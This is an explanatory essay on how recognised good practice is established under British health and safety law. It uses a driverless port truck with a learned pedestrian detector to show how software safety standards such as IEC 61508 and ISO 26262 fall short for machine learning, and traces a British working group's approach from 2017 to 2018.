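# Codifying recognised good practice for the safety assurance of autonomous systems

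## What recognised good practice means and who decides it

Recognised good practice is the set of methods for controlling a risk that a responsible authority, usually a regulator or a court, accepts as satisfying the law in a relevant case. It is central to British health and safety law because that law mostly sets goals and lets employers decide how to meet them. An employer who follows the accepted method for guarding a machine or inspecting a crane seldom has to prove that the method is safe enough. When autonomous systems built with machine learning first appeared, there were very few accepted methods specific to them. Working groups, standards committees and regulators have been writing such methods since about 2017.

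Suppose a firm wants to run a driverless truck in a container port. The truck carries containers between the quay and the stacks at up to 20 km/h, and dock workers sometimes cross its path. For the brakes, steering and emergency stop button, the firm can use engineering standards that inspectors have known for years. The part that detects people is harder to assess with such standards because it is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and not from written instructions. Engineers marked the people in a large number of camera images (the training data), then ran a procedure that adjusted the component's internal numbers until its output matched the marks. The component may detect people very well, but nobody can read those numbers and list the cases in which it will fail, and its performance depends on how closely the port resembles the images.

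The firm therefore states an operational design domain, the conditions in which it intends the truck to work: this yard, floodlit at night, with no fog or snow. This narrows the problem, but the firm must still show that it has done enough to protect the dock workers, and it has no accepted method to cite for the detector.

### The legal meaning of good practice

The authority in a port would be the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain. Other authorities and statutes apply on public roads, though the difficulty is much the same. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), written for its inspectors, defines good practice as any way of controlling a risk that HSE has "judged and recognised" as enough to meet the legal duty, provided that the firm applies it properly and to a case it fits. HSE usually keeps the term "best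 practice" for standards above the legal minimum.

Among the written sources, Approved Codes of Practice, which HSE approves with the consent of the Secretary of State, have the most force. A firm that follows such a code has done enough on the matters the code covers. If prosecutors prove that a firm did not follow the code, the court will find it at fault unless it shows that it complied with the law in some other way (HSE, 2024). HSE's ordinary guidance is not compulsory, but following it will normally be enough. HSE may also recognise guidance from other government departments, standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and guidance agreed by a trade federation or professional institution. An unwritten practice can also qualify if it is well defined and an industry has adopted it.

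HSE expects duty-holders, the people and firms whose work creates the risk, to apply relevant good practice as a minimum. They may take another approach if they can satisfy HSE that it controls the risk at least as well. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE acknowledges that much of the argument in practice is about which good practice is relevant. For example, a site rule for trucks with drivers assumes that someone in the cab can see a person and brake. The port firm could follow that rule in full and still have no way for a driverless truck to detect a person and stop.

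### ALARP and the Edwards test

Good practice provides a quicker way to apply a more basic legal test. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires firms to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers more often speak of risk being "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and HSE treats the two phrases as interchangeable except in formal legal drafting.

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a miner died when the side of an underground roadway gave way. The court held that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes the duty to avert the risk only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The owner must also make this comparison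 before the accident, as a passage that Bampton (2025) quotes in a talk on ALARP makes clear.

The presumption is that the firm will adopt the measure. Unlike in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not.

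The law gives no number for cases between the extremes. The closest is in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE note for inspectors of hazardous installations that has since been withdrawn. It compares a measure's cost per death prevented with the value placed on preventing a death, then about £1 million. Suppose a second, independent sensor would cost the port firm £400,000 over the life of its trucks, and the firm estimates it would prevent a tenth of a death. The cost per death prevented is £4 million, four times that value. Under the note, the threshold for gross disproportion might be a factor of one or two where the risk was already close to "broadly acceptable", the lowest band in HSE's framework, but was at least ten at the edge of the unacceptable band. The firm might therefore be able to refuse the sensor in a yard where the risk is already low, but would have to fit it where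 the risk is close to unacceptable.

The weak point in this calculation is the estimate that the sensor would prevent a tenth of a death. HSE warned that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, even for installations such as chemical plants, which have decades of failure records. If the detector misses people ten times as often as the firm believes, the sensor prevents one death, the factor falls to 0.4, and the firm must fit it anywhere. The calculation is of little use until there is a credible way to estimate how often a learned component fails.

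Lawyers also dispute the gross disproportion test itself. In *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011), a UK Supreme Court case about hearing loss among knitting workers, one judgment called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, cites that remark in support of a proposal to ask simply what is proportionate. The proposal came from the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent review for the British government, and Nail's law firm had lobbied for a substantively identical test. In the UK government's narrower reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers and hoped to finish before the end of 2026. That timetable looked doubtful by the autumn, when Wangmo (2026),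 in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported a think tank's finding that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant headway.

HSE is reviewing its own ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which it issued in 2001 and lightly updated in 2003, but it does not intend to change the principles of its framework for tolerable risk (HSE, 2025). The Edwards test still applies to a firm in a port.

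### Arguing from first principles

A new technology may have no relevant good practice. In that case, the firm follows existing good practice as far as it applies, asks what else would reduce the risk, and then compares each further measure with the sacrifice it would require. HSE calls this deciding on "first principles".

Much existing practice still applies to the port truck. Fences and marked walkways keep people away from vehicles whether or not the vehicle has a driver. HSE prefers such measures. When it decides whether to recognise a practice, it looks for the removal of hazards and for physical controls at the source, with as little reliance as possible on procedures and protective clothing. Other questions remain open, such as whether a lower speed limit, a remote supervisor or the second sensor would help. Professional judgement is enough to settle many of these, by accepting a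 cheap change that removes much of the risk or rejecting a very expensive one that barely alters it. Only the unclear cases need a formal cost-benefit analysis.

Where the potential consequences are high, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operational practice than to arguments about the probability of failure. A firm that presents a high accuracy figure for its detector but has no fence should therefore expect HSE to object.

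Arguing from first principles also takes more work. When good practice fully covers a hazard, the duty-holder does not need to work through individual risk, cost and technical feasibility, because whoever established the practice has already done so. Otherwise, the duty-holder must do all of that analysis and the inspector must check it. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), which a government department drew up with the nuclear industry and its regulators, similarly says that people can use good practice instead of first-principles analysis in common situations, but that it may provide only a starting point in novel ones. Avoiding this work is a large part of why firms want someone to codify good practice for autonomous systems, apart from any gain in safety.

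### The safety case

Engineers commonly set out an argument of this kind as a safety case. The usual British definition is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) takes this definition from a defence standard. The evidence can include test results, analysis, historical records and expert judgement.

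A fragment of the port firm's safety case might run as follows.

- **Claim:** within its operational design domain, the truck will stop before it reaches a person standing in its path.
- **Argument:** the detector recognises a person at 20 metres or more, and the truck can stop in about 11. At 20 km/h it covers nearly 6 metres in the second it takes to respond, and just over 5 more while braking at 3 metres per second squared.
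- **Evidence:** track tests of a fully loaded truck, and the detector's results on recordings from the yard that the engineers kept out of its training.

An assessor can deal with the braking tests quickly, since people have measured stopping distances for a century, but the detector is harder to assess. If it recognised all 3,000 people in the recordings, a standard statistical rule supports a miss rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, provided the recordings are a fair sample of the encounters the truck will have. They might not include a welder crouching beside a container, or a wet reflective jacket under floodlights. An accepted method would specify in advance how many recordings are enough and what they must cover. Without one, the firm and the assessor have to negotiate this.

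Safety cases are usually drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, which puts claims (called goals) in rectangles, the steps of the argument in parallelograms, and the evidence in circles at the bottom. The diagram makes it easy to spot a claim with nothing beneath it, but it doesn't show whether the evidence is any good. It is therefore no substitute for reading the tests, and neither is a long document. The UK government complained in 2026 that safety cases in the nuclear industry had become "excessively detailed" and that consultancies wrote them to tick boxes for regulators.

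### Objectives, standards and rules

Much of the later history depends on which kind of document people chose to write, and the names are easy to confuse. A regulation is a law that the firm must obey. An objective states what the firm must show but not how, for example that the recordings used to test the detector represent the yard. A means of compliance is a method or body of evidence that an authority accepts as meeting the objective, such as a set number of recordings for each kind of weather and lighting. People can agree on an objective long before anyone can justify such a number.

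Guidance is advice, and any organisation can issue it. A consensus standard, such as one from ISO or the British Standards Institution, is a document that a committee of interested parties has approved under published voting rules. Either may contain objectives, means of compliance or both. HSE proposes new legal requirements only if neither guidance, a voluntary industry code nor a British Standard could protect people adequately.

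### Who proposes and who recognises

A group that publishes guidance can only propose good practice, however expert its members are. This applies to the British working group that took up autonomous systems in 2017 as much as to any trade association. The practice becomes recognised only when a regulator or court recognises it, or when an industry adopts it so widely that the authorities treat it as the norm.

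A regulator can help establish recognised good practice, as HSE did for tower cranes. After several fatal accidents, HSE investigated, ran experiments on the mechanical failures, and worked with the industry towards a consensus on good practice. This led to a revision of the British Standard code for the safe use of tower cranes. Because HSE had helped form the consensus, there was little doubt that it would accept the outcome. European law provides a more formal route for some standards by creating a legal presumption that a product which follows them meets the corresponding requirements.

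Courts make their own assessment of good practice. The hearing-loss case turned partly on a government code of practice from 1972, when employers could expose workers to noise of up to 90 decibels. The WIRH's *Baker v Quantum* (2020) recounts that the code stated that lower levels would injure some people. The Supreme Court nevertheless judged the employers by the standards of their time and accepted, by three to two, that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. Good practice can thus protect a firm in court even when it leaves a known risk in place, though it can also go out of date.

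Adoption is the least clear-cut route. A high standard at a few leading companies is not recognised good practice, and HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. If one port operator fits three sensors to every truck, its competitors do not have to do the same. But regulators often cite trade associations' documents in enforcement, even against employers who are not members, according to Howes Percival's *Health and safety guidance, codes of practice, approved codes of practice*.

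The boundary confuses practitioners too. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees Britain's nuclear sites, set up a policy team whose tasks include clearing up misunderstandings about good practice among inspectors and industry (ONR, *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles*, 2026). According to Wangmo, a policy ONR later issued stresses that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe.

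HSE has so far recognised little good practice for artificial intelligence. It set out its position in a statement that HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) dates to January 2026. HSE says there that the 1974 Act applies whatever the technology, describes the benchmarks for AI as still developing, and plans new guidance for 2026/27. It wants AI risk to reach the point where it "is no longer novel". Until then, the port firm has to justify its detector from first principles, and its engineers will probably start from the standards they already use for conventional software.

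## The safety norms written for conventional software, and where they fail for machine learning

Engineers who write software for brakes, aircraft or chemical plants usually follow one of a few standards. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. ISO 26262 adapts it to mass-produced road vehicles. DO-178C, which the aviation bodies RTCA and EUROCAE issued in 2011, covers software in aircraft. The port firm would probably choose IEC 61508, since its truck is neither an aircraft nor a mass-produced road vehicle. The standard would work well for the emergency stop button but poorly for the detector.

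### From hazards to code

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a truck that keeps moving after someone presses the emergency stop. Engineers turn the hazard into a safety requirement that the software must command full braking within a tenth of a second of the press. They then break this into more detailed requirements, for instance that the software reads the button every 20 milliseconds and commands the brakes after two "pressed" readings in a row. A programmer writes a few lines of code to meet them, and a tester writes tests for each requirement.

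All three standards require traceability, which means that the engineers record every link in this chain. An assessor can then start from the hazard and follow the links down to the code and the tests, or start from any line of code and find the requirement it serves.

Engineers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program the tests exercise. The strictest common measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the truck brakes if someone has pressed the button, or if the detector reports a person while the truck is moving. That decision has three conditions and needs at least four tests. If the tests miss some code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

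The method has a good record. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements, even though the techniques used are fairly elementary, mainly code review, testing and automated code analysis. They trace the accidents to flaws in the requirements and the hazard analysis behind them. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, for example, the developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

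### Integrity levels

Few projects have the resources to check all their software as thoroughly as an aircraft's flight controls, so the standards grade software by the risk it carries.

| Standard | Levels, least to most demanding | What sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to 4 | How much risk the safety function must remove |
| DO-178C | Level E to level A | How severe the effect of a failure would be |
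| ISO 26262 | Ordinary quality management, then automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) A to D | Severity, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could keep control |

The level determines which development and testing methods the standard calls for. ISO 26262 has tables that mark each method as highly recommended, recommended or neither at each level. For example, running two independent versions of a function in parallel has no recommendation at ASIL A or B, is recommended at C and is highly recommended at D. Under DO-178C, level C software needs tests that execute every statement, while level A software needs full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

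None of this measures how often the software fails. According to Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ISO 26262 rests on the principle that if engineers develop software rigorously enough for its level, the remaining risk will be acceptable. IEC 61508 sets numerical failure targets for a safety function as a whole, but it too prescribes methods for the software within it. Some engineers objected to this approach long before machine learning was an issue. *Software Safety Arguments*, a paper from the time of DO-178C's predecessor, proposed judging software by categories of evidence largely independent of how it was developed, and described its views as "rather unconventional".

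### The 4+1 principles

The three standards differ in vocabulary and detail, which makes it hard to see what an engineer in a new field should take from them. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly (2013), in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, looked for what they have in common. The three researchers, all at the University of York, arrived at four principles and one more that applies to all the others:

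- **Principle 1:** engineers define safety requirements that address the ways the software could contribute to hazards.
- **Principle 2:** they keep the intent of those requirements as they break them down into detail.
- **Principle 3:** the software satisfies the requirements.
- **Principle 4:** engineers identify and mitigate any hazardous behaviour of the software.
- **Principle 4+1:** the confidence they establish in all this is in proportion to the software's contribution to risk.

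People have died when projects broke these principles. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and could not slow down in time, and two people died. Its designers had sensibly required that the air brakes not deploy in flight. The detailed requirements defined "on the ground" as a weight of more than 12 tons on each main landing gear, or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The pilots, expecting a crosswind, touched down on one side, and the wheels on that side slid over the water without spinning up. The software did exactly what its detailed requirements specified, so the project had met Principle 3, but it had failed on Principle 2.

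Extracting what existing norms share is one way to codify good practice. It produces a short core that most practitioners will already accept, but it can also repeat the norms' omissions. Hawkins and colleagues found such a gap in the standards. All of them covered Principle 3 well, but Principle 4 had weaker support because the standards treated hazard analysis as a system-level activity and did not explicitly require it during software development. Hawkins and colleagues also warned that engineers could lose sight of the principles by ticking boxes.

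### A pedestrian detector under the five principles

The port truck's detector passes the first test reasonably well. The hazard is that the truck hits someone, and the requirement is that the detector recognises any person in the truck's path at 20 metres or more. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) accept in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that such a requirement, although abstract, can be complete and traceable to a hazard.

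The requirement to recognise a person is harder for the engineers to break down. For the emergency stop, the next level of detail was a rule that a programmer could implement. Here, the rule would have to define what a person looks like to a camera. Salay and Czarnecki try defining a person as an upright object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, suitably connected. Anything that fits is very probably a person, but someone in a wheelchair, or half hidden behind a container, does not fit. The definition also depends on "arm" and "leg", which are no easier to define from pixels. Psychologists have found evidence that people grasp such categories partly through examples, which is a reason to use machine learning for the task.

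The training images stand in for detailed requirements, but they are a poor substitute because they cover only the cases they show, plus whatever the network happens to infer. A written rule covers every case to which it applies, including cases nobody has thought of. After the Warsaw accident, investigators could read the 12-ton rule and see what was wrong with it, but they will have no such rule to examine if the port truck hits a crouching welder.

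An assessor also cannot trace a requirement to a line of code or to any of the detector's internal numbers. Conclusions from a close study of one version cannot be carried over to the next, because retraining on slightly different images can produce a very different internal structure, even if the new detector behaves much like the old one.

That leaves Principle 3 dependent almost entirely on tests, and structural coverage offers little help with those. The program that runs a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions in loops, so one photograph can execute nearly every statement, whatever the network was trained to recognise. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, which measures how many of the network's internal units the tests have activated. But engineers usually can't tell what an inactive neuron is for, as they could with an unexecuted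 branch in a program, so it is hard for them to know what test is missing.

ISO 26262 also treats every failed software test as serious, whatever the integrity level. This is reasonable for ordinary programs, where a programmer can correct an error on a known input. A learned component normally gets some of its test images wrong, and retraining it on those may disturb its behaviour on others. Hardware engineers have long accepted a low but non-zero failure rate for parts that wear out, but Salay and Czarnecki point out that the software part of the standard makes no such allowance.

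If the firm asks for a failure rate instead, it would need about a thousand times as many recordings as it has. For a function in continuous use, SIL 2 means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Suppose that someone steps into the truck's path once an hour, that every miss is dangerous, and that nothing else protects them. The detector could then miss no more than one person in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 million independent and representative recordings without a miss.

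Random sampling is particularly bad at finding rare cases. If one encounter in 5,000 involves someone crouching, there is a 55% chance that none of the firm's 3,000 recordings includes a crouching person. The detector could therefore miss every crouching worker in the port and still have a better than even chance of passing the test perfectly.

Principle 4 concerns what else the software might do. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate it with a Boeing 777 that gave its pilots false warnings and dangerous autopilot commands near Perth in 2005. Its software had correctly stopped using a faulty accelerometer, but after a restart it no longer treated the sensor as faulty, and used it again when the backup failed. Engineers could have found the flaw by studying the design systematically. The equivalent in a learned component might be a detector that relies on orange jackets to recognise people because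 nearly everyone in the training images wears one. The test recordings come from the same yard and contain the same jackets, so the detector passes for the wrong reason. Salay and Czarnecki propose that engineers analyse why each test passed or failed, but engineers can do this only if they can interpret the network.

Autonomous systems can be dangerous without malfunctioning. For example, people who supervise an automated vehicle may stop paying attention because it nearly always works. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as harm from malfunctioning behaviour, so Salay and colleagues recommended a broader definition. ISO has since addressed harm from intended functions in a separate standard, ISO 21448.

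For ordinary software, engineers justify greater confidence at a higher integrity level by using more of the methods in the tables. Many of those methods do not apply to the detector, so a higher level requires more methods that the engineers cannot use.

One solution is to rely less on the detector. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a computerised system to protect the reactor and an independent hard-wired one. Because the hard-wired system backs up the computerised one, the engineers could justify the computerised system with less evidence than it would have needed alone. The port firm could similarly fit a laser scanner with a conventional program that stops the truck for any object in its path. Salay and Czarnecki suggest formally deciding whether a conventional program would be enough before any use of machine learning. Engineers cannot completely specify "detect all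 pedestrians within 10 metres", but they can completely specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres", and should program that instead if it is good enough. The truck would then stop for plastic sheeting as well as for people, which may be tolerable in a port but much less so on a motorway. The scanner and the detector would also have to fail independently, and heavy rain could affect both.

### The requirements of 1996

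Researchers saw most of these difficulties well before driverless vehicles became common. Morgan and Austin (1995) wrote in *Safety critical neural networks* that engineers lacked both trusted techniques for using neural networks in safety-critical systems and "rigid" ways to specify the networks, meaning ways not open to misinterpretation.

A year later, the same two researchers and a colleague, Bedford, published a list of what a standard for such networks would have to contain. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2019) reproduces it as 18 requirements. The standard should specify how developers obtain the high-level goals for the network, what they must do to ensure that the training data represent those goals, and which types of network they may use. An independent team should test whether the network has learned the principles behind its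 training data or only the examples. Developers should establish how the network can fail and with what consequences. The standard should also specify how much managers and staff need to know about neural networks.

Nearly all of this could appear in a document written today. However, most of the items name a subject the standard should cover without specifying what it should require. For example, "Specify what should be done" to make the training data adequate is a good instruction for a standards committee, but an engineer can't act on it.

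The item calling for the team to investigate the network's behaviour over the whole space of possible inputs is also out of date. This is feasible for a network that takes four instrument readings, each with 100 possible values, because there are only 100 million combinations. But for a greyscale camera image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 shades, the number of possible images has about 740,000 digits. Developers can only sample such a space, and most of it is noise that no camera will record.

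Alexander and colleagues, members of the British working group, compared the list with their own draft objectives more than two decades later. They found a match for everything they considered within their scope. The list's main omission was updates to a network already in service, which they attributed to the age of the list.

The gap in the norms did limited harm while few people gave neural networks direct control of anything dangerous. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper from the early 2000s, notes that safety-critical applications typically used such networks only to give advice, if they used them at all. Vehicles that act on a learned detector's output lack that protection.

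### Checking ISO 26262 method by method

Revising the standards for machine learning requires knowing specifically where they fail. Salay and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, went through ISO 26262 and found five areas that a learned component affects: the kinds of hazard, the kinds of fault, the use of training data in place of a specification, the scale at which developers use machine learning, and the prescribed software techniques.

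For the last of these, they examined 75 techniques in the software part of the standard, of which 34 apply to individual software units. They sorted these 34 into techniques that work unchanged, those that need adapting and those that make no sense for a learned component. Tests that treat the unit as a closed box, such as trying values at the edge of the permitted range, work unchanged. A walk-through, in which colleagues read through a design together, needs adapting because nobody can read a neural network that way. About 40% of the 34 fell into the last group, including the ban on using one variable name for two purposes, which has no counterpart in a network.

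That figure probably understates the problem. It counts a rule about variable names the same as a major form of testing, and many of the highly recommended techniques that still applied belonged to the lower integrity levels. The researchers also assumed that a conventional program still connected the learned units. A developer can instead train a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, which leaves no separate units to assess. The researchers recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage this approach.

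The following year, Salay and Czarnecki assessed every requirement in the software part. They counted 83 methods this time and used a finer measure, giving each method a weight of 2 if the standard highly recommends it, 1 if it recommends it and 0 otherwise. They then calculated the share of the total weight that would remain if the component lacked either a specification or an interpretable implementation.

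| Condition of the component | Verification methods that survive | Testing methods that survive |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret it | 50% | 52% |
| Has a specification, but people cannot interpret it | 26% | 97% |

"Verification" here means checking a design or implementation against the level above it, for instance by inspection, while "testing" means running it. A neural pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor an interpretable implementation, so it has the problems in both rows. If a method is useful only when it can handle both, at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain. These figures rest on the researchers' own judgements of which methods apply, and a method that applies may still work badly. Verification loses the most methods, and it is the step with the best record in aviation. Bloomfield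 and Rushby likewise identify specification and verification as the steps that learned components make difficult.

The two Waterloo papers also propose repairs, such as stating the purpose of each technique without prescribing the means. The rule about variable names exists to make a program clearer, so the standard could ask for accepted ways of increasing clarity instead. Part of the standard would then set objectives rather than prescribe methods, but someone would still have to decide which methods are acceptable.

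Another fix is to write a partial specification, backed by explicit requirements for the training and test data. Engineers cannot define a pedestrian completely, but they can state that nothing over eight feet tall is one, or that shifting an image by one pixel should not change the answer. They can use such properties in training, check the trained network against some of them, and monitor others while the vehicle is running. The height limit only helps to remove false alarms, since a detector that never reported anyone would satisfy it. To rule out missed pedestrians, engineers would need a condition sufficient to identify one, which would again depend on undefined terms such as "arms" and "legs".

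### Supplementing the old norms

Despite these problems, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues at York (2024) argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes" but that engineers must supplement them. The co-authors include Hawkins and Habli, who had helped to formulate the 4+1 principles.

McDermid and colleagues start from the whole vehicle. Engineers still have to look for single points of failure, whoever or whatever is driving, and conventional methods still apply to the many conventional components in an autonomous system. Autonomy itself is not new. The Docklands Light Railway in London has run without drivers for decades, and they count it among systems with good safety records, though its tracks are closed to the public and a signalling system controls the traffic. The difficulty comes from open surroundings, goals that people can only partly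 define, and machine learning, so they would add new methods there. Loss of communications, for instance, is a familiar failure, but it needs fresh analysis if no one is on board any longer to deal with it.

This is compatible with the Waterloo findings, which mostly concern individual components. In the port, the brakes, the emergency stop and the fence can go through the usual process, and the truck's safety case can keep its usual structure. For the detector, the new methods have to do more than supplement the existing ones, because they must provide most of the assurance that specification, code review and structural coverage provide elsewhere.

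McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach, like the standards for autonomous systems, is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs. The port firm would still not know whether its 3,000 recordings are enough. The technology's performance is a separate problem. In 2025 the US National Academies called for stronger safeguards and testing, and Gaulin reports in *National Academies Report Calls for Stronger Machine Learning Safety Standards* that machine learning was still less reliable than safety-critical operation requires.

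The committees responsible for the old standards are also supplementing them. BSI, the British Standards Institution, has published draft text for a third edition of IEC 61508 that sorts artificial intelligence into technology classes. Broadly, class I is technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and the draft covers it only in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A neural pedestrian detector would belong in class II at best. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

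ISO 26262 is moving at a similar pace. According to UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the third edition will tailor the software part to machine learning and is not expected before 2027. According to DIN's *Road vehicles* project page, work on that part began in October 2024, and the new version would replace one from December 2018. ISO has meanwhile published a separate document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. Eight years after the first Waterloo analysis, Iyenghar (2025), in *Bridging Gaps in ISO 26262 for Testing Machine Learning (ML) Systems*, still saw a need for the main standard to add development phases specific to machine learning. The railway sector is also amending its existing standard. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the European standard for railway software, mainly offers clarifications and supplementary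 guidance on machine learning.

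## How a British working group chose its approach, 2017 to 2018

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association for system safety practitioners, set up its Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG) in 2017, before any of these revisions was available. A participant wrote in *Request for info*, a post on an engineers' forum, that nobody at the first meeting could name another group working in the area. The group knew the existing standards, because people involved with DO-178, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 were well represented.

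Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018), three of the group's members, explained its plans in *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, a paper for the Club's York symposium in February 2018. They thought the time was right because companies were already testing autonomous systems in public and accidents had begun. They cited a Tesla that had hit a lorry in Florida in May 2016 while the car's automated controls were operating.

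### Open membership and a yearly update

*SCSC Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group* (Alexander, 2018) set out terms of reference that let anyone join. Membership meant little more than being on a mailing list and accepting the copyright policy. The group would meet three or four times a year to settle contentious points, and volunteers would do the detailed work between meetings. All members could comment on a late draft before publication.

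Anyone would be free to use and adapt the group's main results, which made them easy for a standards committee to borrow. The group wanted this, and one of its objectives was to identify standards it could influence. Its terms contained no voting rules, so it could write guidance but not a consensus standard.

The group planned to update the guidance every year, in time for the February symposium, until it was clearly no longer required, most likely because formal standards had caught up. It kept to this schedule only briefly. SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V2* (2020) came out a year after the first edition, but SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V3* (2022) took nearly two more years. In May 2026, the third edition was still the latest on SCSC's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* page. On the same page, the group says that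 current practices and standards do not adequately address autonomous systems.

### Principles drawn from earlier failures

Members of the group had seen similar initiatives fail, often in what they called "a mire of complexity or vague generality". They adopted working principles to avoid both problems.

The working group chose to stay out of the debate about where "automatic" ends and "autonomous" begins. A committee could argue for months about which word fits a port truck that follows fixed routes but relies on a learned detector, and the argument would not make dock workers safer. The group decided to work on any system for which engineers currently struggled to make a convincing safety argument. It preferred examples to abstract discussion, even if the examples were fictitious and too simple.

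The group decided to consider a system's whole life without prescribing a lifecycle, meaning a fixed sequence of development stages. Developers use many different lifecycles, so many would find guidance built around one impractical. The members expected autonomous systems to receive software updates much more often than aircraft do.

They also expected people to solve problems for particular tasks and environments first, and to generalise later. This was hard to reconcile with the aim of writing guidance for every sector. In SASWG's *Safety-Related Challenges for Autonomous Systems* (2018), the group looked for challenges that applied to a range of systems and industries. A problem found only in ports would have been a weak candidate for inclusion, even if people could solve it soonest.

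The group decided to consider security and ethics only where they affected safety, because either subject could have taken up the whole project. Autonomous systems raise new security problems, some involving data rather than software, which would be enough work by themselves. The group also did not commit itself to any ethical system. Menon and Alexander, who later summarised the group's position, noted that people often disagree about which behaviour would be ethically appropriate. The group could still ask what safety requirements might follow from an ethical decision made by someone else.

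### The American guide of 2007

The group decided to cover only what was specific to autonomy and to refer readers to existing standards for everything else. It was particularly wary of repeating established safety practice, because an autonomous system has nearly all the safety problems of a conventional one, and writers intimidated by the new problems can easily end up writing about the familiar ones instead.

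Its example of the failure was the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), which Alexander and two colleagues, Kelly and Herbert, had criticised in 2009. The guide consists mainly of 30 "safety precepts" for people who buy and design unmanned military systems. Asterisks mark the 22 precepts that apply equally to crewed systems, such as running a safety programme that follows the usual military standard and minimising the use of hazardous materials. Definitions, including entries for "blast" and "burning", take up 27 of the guide's 95 or so pages.

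The eight remaining precepts are more useful for the group's purpose. One requires operators to consider an unmanned system unsafe until they can verify that it is in a safe state. This matters when a drone returns with a weapon that failed to release, because there is nobody on board to report it.

The guide can reasonably be defended because it filled real gaps in policy. It compares its precepts with more than 115 existing policies, standards and other documents, and finds that 12 precepts did not appear in departmental or service policy at all. However, eight of those 12 have an asterisk, so most of the gaps had little to do with the absence of a crew.

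Alexander and colleagues also conceded that the 2009 critique had probably misjudged the audience by assuming that the guide was for safety engineers. The guide's preface also names programme managers and designers, who may need reminding of the basics. A machine-learning developer who has never seen a safety case may need the basics too. Guidance that leaves out established practice saves an experienced safety engineer time, but this developer then has to read several other documents as well. The Department of Defense later issued an updated version of the guide, the *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021).

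### Objectives before methods

The group decided to define what an autonomous system must achieve to be safe before specifying how developers should achieve or demonstrate it. DO-178C was one of its models. Any methods the group prescribed for learned components in 2018 would have been unproven. If an objective was impossible to meet at the time, the group would say so, for example by putting it in a separate part of the document.

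Objectives can also be too general to be useful. One of the American precepts, which were objectives too, requires designers to minimise the risk of mishaps in all phases of a system's life. This is uncontroversial, but it gives designers no specific action to take. The list of requirements from 1996 had a similar weakness. To avoid this problem, the group thought through concrete technologies while it wrote the objectives, starting with a medical example.

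### A machine that reads scans

The fictitious system in the 2018 paper decides what should happen to a patient after a scan. Conventional software prepares the image, and a neural network then gives one of three answers. "All-Clear" means no further action is needed, "Treatment" starts a course of treatment with unpleasant and possibly serious side effects, and "Re-Image" means another scan is needed. The network does not change after training, so the same image always gets the same answer.

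The imaging system is simpler than the port truck in most ways, since its images come only from approved scanners and its network has only three possible outputs. But the truck can stop when its detector is unsure, and the imaging system has no equivalent safe option. Treating a healthy patient or clearing a sick one does harm, and even a needless second scan causes worry or delays treatment. Alexander and colleagues considered the example unrealistically easy, and warned that if engineers could not show this system was safe, they had little chance of doing so for autonomous cars.

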